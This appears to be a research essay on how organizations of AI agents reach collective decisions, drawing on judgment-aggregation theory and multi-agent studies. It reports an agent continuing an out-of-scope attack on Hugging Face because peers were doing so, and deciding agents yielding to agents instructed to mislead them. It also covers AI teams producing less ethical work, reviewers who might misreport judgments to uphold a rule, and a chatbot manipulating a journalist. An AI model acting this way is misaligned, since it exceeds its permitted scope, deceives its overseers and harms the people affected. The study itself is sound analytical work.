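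The groups also tended to return to the answer that the underlying model gave when asked directly. On questions with only two answers, the final majority matched that answer in 59 to 76 per cent of cases, even though the experimenters had assigned the agents' starting positions. Asking the model once is therefore some guide to what a group of its copies will decide, and possibly a better one than counting the starting positions, but it would have mispredicted the majority in 24 to 41 per cent of cases.

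Wan and colleagues found that agents' positions converged, whereas the distance between agents in Flechtner's study rose slightly, from about 6.5 to between 6.8 and 6.9. The studies' different designs probably explain this. Wan and colleagues assigned agents opposing positions on a yes-or-no question, so the agents could converge a lot. Flechtner's agents mostly started from their own similar views and answered dozens of graded questions, on which they could drift apart a little. Human assemblies started far apart and moved closer, from 18.8 to 17.6.

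Flechtner also examined how members' reasons relate to their conclusions, using the *Deliberative Reason Index*. For each pair of members, this index compares how similarly they rate the considerations (*c*) with how similarly they rank the policies (*p*):

index = 1 − 2 × the average of |*c* − *p*| over all pairs.

The measure is high when how much people agree on reasons matches how much they agree on conclusions. Discussion raised it by about 0.10 in human assemblies. In groups of language models with detailed instructions for deliberating, it rose by about 0.03, with a confidence interval that includes zero. It rose most on a practical question about a bridge and fell on some ethically contested topics, such as a begging policy.

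In a small follow-up of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the agents personas drawn from real participants' answers. This made them more diverse than people, with an average distance of 27.7, but the index did not rise. The agents came to agree more about the considerations, while their agreement about policies stayed the same. Flechtner infers from this that language models adjust their reasons to fit their conclusions. The evidence is weak, because that should have raised the index. Still, the follow-up suggests that a forecaster should not assume views on the premises will stay the same after a discussion.

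Discussion can change which procedure a group in effect follows. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent decide after reading five others' answers and reasons. They told some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most of the deciding models coped with one or two misleading agents, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three or more. One model was right less than 10 per cent of the time when all five were misleading it. The deciding agent formally had complete authority, but it largely followed the majority. The experiment used older models and agents that had been told to mislead, so it shows what can happen under pressure rather than what usually happens.

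Similar pressure may have played a part in a real incident. Großmann cites an investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, conducted by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Testing this agent alone would not have shown how it would respond to other agents that had already joined the attack.

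Discussion can also improve a group's answers. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) tested language models from three families on estimating quantities in images, reviewing research papers, detecting hidden malicious behaviour by an AI agent and forecasting sports results. On all four tasks, discussion reduced the group's error more than combining independent answers did, and the results suggested that diversity was one of the causes. These tasks mostly have answers that can be checked, unlike the moral and political questions on which other studies found problems. But even when discussion improves a group's answers, they are still hard to predict from what its members thought beforehand, because the group has learned something during the discussion.

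### Divided work

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same language model on 12 tasks. In ten, a consultancy had to write a business proposal, for example to increase a regional bank's profits. Each of these proposal tasks was based on a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company for harming the public. In the other two, a software team had to build a news recommendation system or a policy for treating possible sepsis in intensive care. The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, while the software team's managers divided the work among programmers.

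Shen and colleagues scored each result for business success and for ethics. A proposal's ethics score measured how well it fitted the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. The software's ethics score depended on how much misinformation the system recommended or how many cases of sepsis it missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business success but lower on ethics.

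The ethics gap on the proposals was 2.9 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored well on ethics, but a gap of 2.3 points remained when Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' work less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Transcripts suggest that dividing the work was one cause. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned only to search the web or project profits contributed without considering them. Single agents saw the whole problem and always discussed the ethics. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards against misinformation, whereas 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model alone.

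The theorems do not cover this situation, because an agent that has judged only the projected profits has an incomplete judgment set. If a forecaster asked the agent about the whole proposal, it might well object, but its opinion would not affect what the organization does. Similarly, if the insurer let System 1 decide whether the policy covers the loss and System 2 decide whether the loss is genuine, the insurer would pay the claim even though System 2 would refuse if asked about the whole claim.

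The teams differed from single agents in other ways, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from divided work. Colleagues ignored some agents who objected and then stopped emailing them, which is a failure of discussion. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation even though it had designed a more balanced system. Shen and colleagues also tested 90 versions of the consultancy, with different structures and between 3 and 16 agents, and found that the gap did not depend strongly on size or structure.

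It did depend on the model. The table shows the average difference that working in a team made to the ethics score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business proposals | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly closed in two settings and did not change in the third. Claude Sonnet 4 showed large gaps like those of Opus 4.1, but two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the teamwork instructions.

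These results show that testing a single agent can give a badly wrong prediction of how a team will behave, and that the size of the error differs between models and tasks. They do not support a general rule that teams of AI systems behave worse than their members. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which business success and ethics conflict, so the gap may well be smaller in ordinary work.

### What a forecaster would need

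How well a forecaster can predict a group's decision from its members' conclusions alone depends on how close the vote is. Suppose that the claims panel votes on whether the policy covers the loss and whether the loss is genuine, and that each member who would refuse the claim is equally likely to reject only the first condition, only the second, or both. If one of the five members would pay the claim, the panel pays it only 7 per cent of the time, so predicting a refusal is fairly safe. If two would pay it, as in the example, the panel pays it 44 per cent of the time, and the members' conclusions are almost useless without their views on the two conditions.

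The forecaster also has to know the agenda, including how finely it divides the conditions and whether the members vote on the company's rule for paying claims.

The procedure an organization follows in practice matters as well as the one it has written down. The insurer's handbook may say that a senior AI system decides after hearing the others, but the results of Ko and colleagues suggest checking whether that system ever overrules a majority. The most useful past decisions to check are those in which the majority view on the conditions supported a different outcome from the majority view on payment, because any of the usual procedures would explain the other decisions.

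If the panel treats its earlier votes as binding, the forecaster also needs to know the order of its decisions. A panel that first finds that the policy covers the loss and then votes against paying has to conclude that the loss is not genuine, and the customer may then be accused of fraud. This assumes that whoever makes the later decision knows about the earlier ones. Many facts disappeared in the discussions that Wan and colleagues studied, so a finding recorded only in messages may not reach the agents who are supposed to apply it.

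Finally, the forecaster needs to know what the members think about the conditions when the panel votes. Views collected before a discussion may be out of date, and a member who works on only one part of the claim may have no view on the rest that affects the decision. The forecaster can run copies of the AI systems through the whole process many times and record how often each result occurs, which captures the effects of discussion and divided work without having to separate them. The two adjusters cannot go through the same claim a hundred times, so the forecaster still has to ask them what they think about the policy and the loss.

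## Specifying the goals of organizations with AI members

A designer, unlike a forecaster, can choose how an organization will work. She can specify the goals of its members, by training the AI systems and instructing the people. She can specify the procedure that combines the members' judgments. Or she can specify how the organization as a whole must behave, without specifying how it achieves this. Work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, is closest to the first option because it usually concerns the goals of a single system.

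### A release decision

Suppose a software company has two AI reviewers and one person decide whether to release each product. All three accept the rule that the company should release a product if and only if it is tested and authorized. They disagree about which of these conditions one product meets. The person thinks the tests were too narrow to count, and the second AI reviewer thinks the authorization covers only an earlier version.

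| | Tested? | Authorized? | Release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI reviewer 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| AI reviewer 2 | yes | no | no |
| Person | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The votes have the same pattern as in the contract case, so the procedure settles the release. If the reviewers vote on the two conditions, the company releases the product, and if they vote only on the release, it does not. If they take the three questions in sequence and treat earlier answers as binding, the result depends on which question comes last:

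| Last question | What the company concludes |
| --- | --- |
| Release? | tested, authorized, release |
| Authorized? | tested, not authorized, no release |
| Tested? | authorized, not tested, no release |

In every row, each member follows the rule. The company does too, since it releases the product exactly when it has found the product both tested and authorized. Training the AI reviewers to follow the rule more firmly would therefore change nothing. Of the two refusals, one sends the company back to the manager who signs authorizations and the other sends it back to the testers.

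### When the rule is open to vote

Now suppose that the reviewers also vote on the rule, and that all three still accept it. The majority judgments are that the product is tested, that it is authorized, that the rule is right and that the company should not release the product. Any three of these can be true together, but not all four, so if the company votes on them in sequence, it must overrule the majority on the last one. If the rule comes last, the company has already decided not to release a product that it found to be tested and authorized, so it must reject a rule that every member accepts. Six of the 24 possible orders lead to this result, and only six lead the company to release the product.

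An organization could do this without planning to. If it decides case by case and later writes a policy to fit those decisions, it has in effect decided the rule last.

Other procedures protect the rule better. Distance-based aggregation keeps it, because overruling a unanimous vote adds three to the total disagreement, while overruling a two-to-one vote adds only one. The company then has to break a tie among the other three questions. Supermajority voting also remains consistent, but in a large group the required support rises from more than two thirds to more than three quarters, because the largest minimally inconsistent set now has four members instead of three.

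If the reviewers can vote on the rule, one simple safeguard no longer works. While the rule is fixed, the company can accept a proposition if all three reviewers accept it, and otherwise accept its negation. This would block this release and never produces a contradiction. But if the person comes to reject the rule, then in standard logic she must favour releasing a product that she considers untested, just as the judge who rejected the law of contract had to find the defendant liable. The company would then deny that the product is tested, deny that it is authorized, refuse to release it and reject the rule. These judgments are contradictory, because a product that fails both conditions and stays unreleased conforms to the rule.

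A designer therefore has a reason to keep the rule off the reviewers' agenda. But then they cannot correct a bad rule, so she may want to let them amend it at separate meetings, before they know which products the change will affect.

### What the theorems imply for each choice

The impossibility theorems assume nothing about members' goals, so members with identical goals can still cast the votes in the example if they interpret the evidence differently. Specifying goals makes contradictions less likely only if it narrows the range of disagreement.

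Some good goals also give members a reason to misreport their judgments, as judge 1 had in the contract case. If the company votes on the two conditions, AI reviewer 2 can prevent a release that it considers unauthorized by denying that the product has been tested. A reviewer that cares about the rule might therefore lie to uphold it. A designer who chooses this procedure has to specify honesty about each condition as well as commitment to the rule.

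The theorems show what the designer must give up in choosing a procedure. If the rule is fixed, the group can decide each question separately and stay consistent as long as she gives some or all members a veto. If the rule is open, only a dictatorship meets all the conditions of the canonical theorem, so she must drop one of them, and the theorems don't determine which is least valuable.

A specification of conduct can be impossible to meet. No company can both follow the majority on every question and never contradict itself, whatever its reviewers think. It can also be too weak, like "follow the rule", which all three results of the sequential vote satisfy. A more useful specification would refer to the facts and require the company to release only products that really are tested and authorized. No aggregation rule can guarantee this, because reviewers make mistakes, but some procedures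 come closer than others. If each of the three is right about each condition 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chances of error are:

| | Releases a product that meets only one condition | Withholds a product that meets both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote on each condition | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Majority vote on release | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| All three must confirm both conditions | under 0.1% | 47% |

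If the two AI reviewers always make the same mistakes, they decide every majority vote, and the first error rises to 9 per cent under both voting procedures. If all three reviewers must confirm both conditions, it stays below 1 per cent. The designer still has to decide how many good products she would hold back to stop one bad one, which depends on her values and her market.

### Agents composed of agents

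A more ambitious approach would describe an organization and its members in the same terms, so that we could state goals for both in one theory. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit argues that AI alignment lacks a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, such as corporations made of departments and states made of citizens. He compares this to the time before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists all knew something about conflict and cooperation but had no common mathematics for them.

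Kulveit sets three requirements for such a theory. First, the objects at every level must be of the same type, so that the same theory applies when a company is part of something larger. This excludes any theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract, since a contract is not an agent. Second, the theory must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels. Third, it must represent what agents believe and want, as well as what they do.

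In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Filan, Kulveit makes this complaint about social choice theory, the general study of collective decisions. He adds that the theory describes only the upward direction, from members to group, and has no easy way to express that a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. His other example is a cult whose members approve of what it does. Their stated preferences show no conflict with the cult, although it has taken away much of their ability to act for themselves.

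Judgment aggregation comes closer to the first requirement than this criticism suggests. An aggregation rule turns judgment sets into another judgment set, so one panel's judgments can serve as a single member's judgments in a larger panel. (The grouping can still change the result. If nine people vote in three panels of three, four of them can win by forming majorities in two panels.) Lee and colleagues' theory of pooled probability distributions meets the requirement too. But Kulveit is right about the downward direction, because an aggregation rule takes members' judgments as given and so cannot represent a company that tries to change them.

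Kulveit thinks this direction will matter more as organizations rely on AI. Corporations already do some of their thinking with spreadsheets, and they could gradually move more of it to AI systems while remaining the same agents. He suspects that corporations treat people well partly because they need human brains, and that this reason will weaken. He compares these corporations to states funded by oil or diamonds, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less democratic. Filan objected that Norway and Australia are rich in resources and democratic. Kulveit replied that he was claiming only a tendency, and that it may matter whether a country had good institutions before it found the resources.

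On the forum where *Hierarchical Agency* appeared, one reader asked if the main question is still whether the agents at the top are aligned. Kulveit answered that the composite agent need not be the powerful one, and gave the example of a university's tea appreciation society, which has some agency but not much. Another reader argued that a single human mind is not well described as a collection of agents, and that the first generally intelligent AI systems won't be either. That may be so, but the objection doesn't apply to companies, whose members clearly are agents.

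A third objection was that people who study economies, nations and minds use mathematics for the parts but combine many tools to understand the whole. Kulveit defended a formal theory by arguing that an AI system may lose its understanding of a word like "honesty" when heavily trained towards it, whereas a mathematical objective would keep its meaning. This is a reason to want a formal theory, but it does not show that one exists. Another commenter doubted that such a theory exists, because in physics laws that hold for small parts often fail for large collections of them.

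One later reply shows how a single definition could cover both levels without treating every group as an agent. Under this definition, a choice is intentional if some beliefs and some utility function would make it the only best choice. Two players who each toss a coin in a guessing game can pass this test separately, if each expects the opponent to anticipate any fixed choice. They fail it as a pair because their joint choice produces a random mixture of outcomes, and no utility function ranks a mixture above every outcome in it. If both made fixed choices, the pair would pass. The model is very simple, but it suggests that Kulveit's first requirement may be achievable.

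Even with such a theory, the designer would have to say what she wants the organization to be aligned with. Proponents of a "phylogeny of agents", a map of how economics, biology and other fields arrived at their different ideas of agency, imagine a firm run entirely by AI systems. The firm obeys market regulations, rewards its shareholders and achieves its programmed objectives. It also competes in a race that harms everybody, and it is so finely tuned for efficiency that a sudden shock could destroy it. They conclude that the firm can be both aligned and misaligned, depending on which kind of agent one takes it to be.

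The example is good, but it does not require different kinds of agency. Profit, legality, effects on others and resilience are separate standards, and a firm can meet some and fail others even if we describe it as only one kind of agent. The same is true of the software company. If it releases the product, it follows the rule as applied to its own findings but goes against most of its reviewers. If the authorization covers only the earlier version, the company also breaks the rule as applied to the facts.

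### One specification from many people's judgments

A designer faces a similar problem when she writes a specification for one AI system on behalf of many people. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, asks people to compare pairs of responses rather than state principles. Developers train a "reward model" to predict which response people will prefer, then adjust the language model to produce responses that score well.

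Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that this method becomes a voting rule when people disagree. In an idealized case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can score every response independently, the standard method ranks responses by their *Borda score*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the response to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose three people rank three responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Against the other two responses, A scores 0.6, B 0.7 and C 0.2, so B wins, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. Many developers, however, first replace the individual answers to each comparison with the majority's answer. This looks like data cleaning, but it makes A the winner, because the method then ranks responses by how many of the others each one beats.

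Both versions aggregate preferences among whole responses. Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey take only these preferences as input. Logically connected principles come up only in a footnote on constitutional AI, in which the language model criticizes and revises its responses according to written principles. Halpern and colleagues note that somebody has to aggregate preferences over those principles too, and then use discretion when the principles conflict.

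An and Du (2026) say in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that one can read constitutional AI as a move from aggregating preferences to aggregating judgments about principles and their applications. They cite List and Pettit's theorem, as does *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), but they do not define an agenda of principles or work out what the theorem implies for it. They leave open whose principles to use, which conflicts matter and how to break ties.

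The difference between preferences and judgments matters when specifying an organization's goals. *The Limits of Tolerance* (2025), which concerns how courts identify community standards, points out that someone may judge an act permissible and still prefer that it be banned. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticizes current methods for confusing people's judgments about a particular norm with their all-things-considered preferences. Someone who prefers one response to another may think it kinder but less honest, and the comparison records only the preference.

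A specification that does consist of principles can contain a discursive dilemma. Suppose that three people vote on how an AI assistant should treat what its users tell it:

| | It must never reveal a user's secret | It must always warn people in danger | Some warnings require revealing a secret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Person 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Person 3 | yes | yes | no |
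| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each person's view is coherent, but a specification built from the majority judgments would give the assistant two instructions and state that it cannot always follow both. Asking people to compare responses would hide this conflict. When a secret was dangerous, they would have to choose between a response that gave a warning and one that kept the secret. The reward model would learn whichever choice was more popular, without recording why, and that choice might vary from case to case.

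Kulveit warns that an AI system with conflicting instructions and no procedure for resolving them will still resolve them somehow, and "whatever happens could be interpreted as being aligned with something". He cites the Microsoft chatbot that tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. This embarrassed Microsoft, but it fit the chatbot's instructions to be engaging and gave the journalist a famous story.

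Applying the theorems to training is harder than applying them to written principles. An and Du report Dai and Fleisig's warning that the space of possible responses is vast and the model changes while people are still judging it, so Arrow's theorem is suggestive but does not settle what training can achieve. A list of written principles is closer to a fixed agenda, but the theorems apply only if the principles are precise enough to imply or exclude one another. "Be kind" and "be honest" do not contradict each other until someone specifies a case. The designer can then resolve the conflict by ranking the principles, which amounts to voting on them in sequence, and the ranking determines whose view prevails.

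Readers of *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus*, a forum post about List and Pettit's theorem, disagreed about whether voting is necessary. One argued that a superintelligent AI could gather everybody's evidence and update on it. If two people each see one of two tossed coins, reporting what they saw is a better way to find out whether both landed heads than combining their opinions. Another replied that this requires everyone to agree on how to interpret the evidence, and that deciding how much weight to give each person's interests is a moral question. Both have a point, because the company's reviewers could probably settle their disagreement by reading the same test report and the same authorization, but the three people couldn't settle whether secrets matter more than warnings by reading any document.

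### Whether aligned members guarantee an aligned organization

Aligned members do not guarantee an aligned organization, but the impossibility theorems do not prove this. The theorems concern consistency, and a consistent organization can be badly misaligned. For example, a company that openly releases everything untested has no contradiction in its judgments. Conversely, two inconsistent findings may do no harm if nobody acts on them.

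The argument from the theorems to the conclusion requires a definition of an aligned member that allows aligned members to disagree. If they agreed on every question by definition, any procedure that respects unanimity would give the organization the same judgments. The argument also requires a standard for the organization other than consistency, and a reason to think that the organization's procedure will violate that standard on judgments its members could actually hold.

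The release example can supply all of these with one change. Suppose the rule also requires documentation, and each reviewer thinks the product fails a different one of the three conditions. All three would refuse to release it, just as the workers all rejected the pay sacrifice, but if they vote on each condition separately, the company releases it. If the product really is undocumented, the group makes the wrong decision even though each member alone would have made the right one. A guarantee has to hold in every case, so this one counterexample refutes it without an impossibility theorem.

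However, the counterexample depends on the procedure. If the reviewers had voted only on the release, the company would have made the right decision, as it would whenever most of its members did. Under this procedure, members who reliably make the right decision guarantee that the organization does too. But the company would then have no view of its own about what was wrong with the product, which may matter to the people who have to fix it.

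Aligned members can fail for reasons unrelated to aggregation. A single reviewer who sincerely accepts the rule will release an untested product if somebody shows her a forged test report. The experiments on AI organizations give further reasons to doubt the guarantee.

One misaligned member does not necessarily make the organization misaligned. If all three reviewers must confirm both conditions for release, a reviewer that always votes for release cannot get an untested product approved when the other two are careful.
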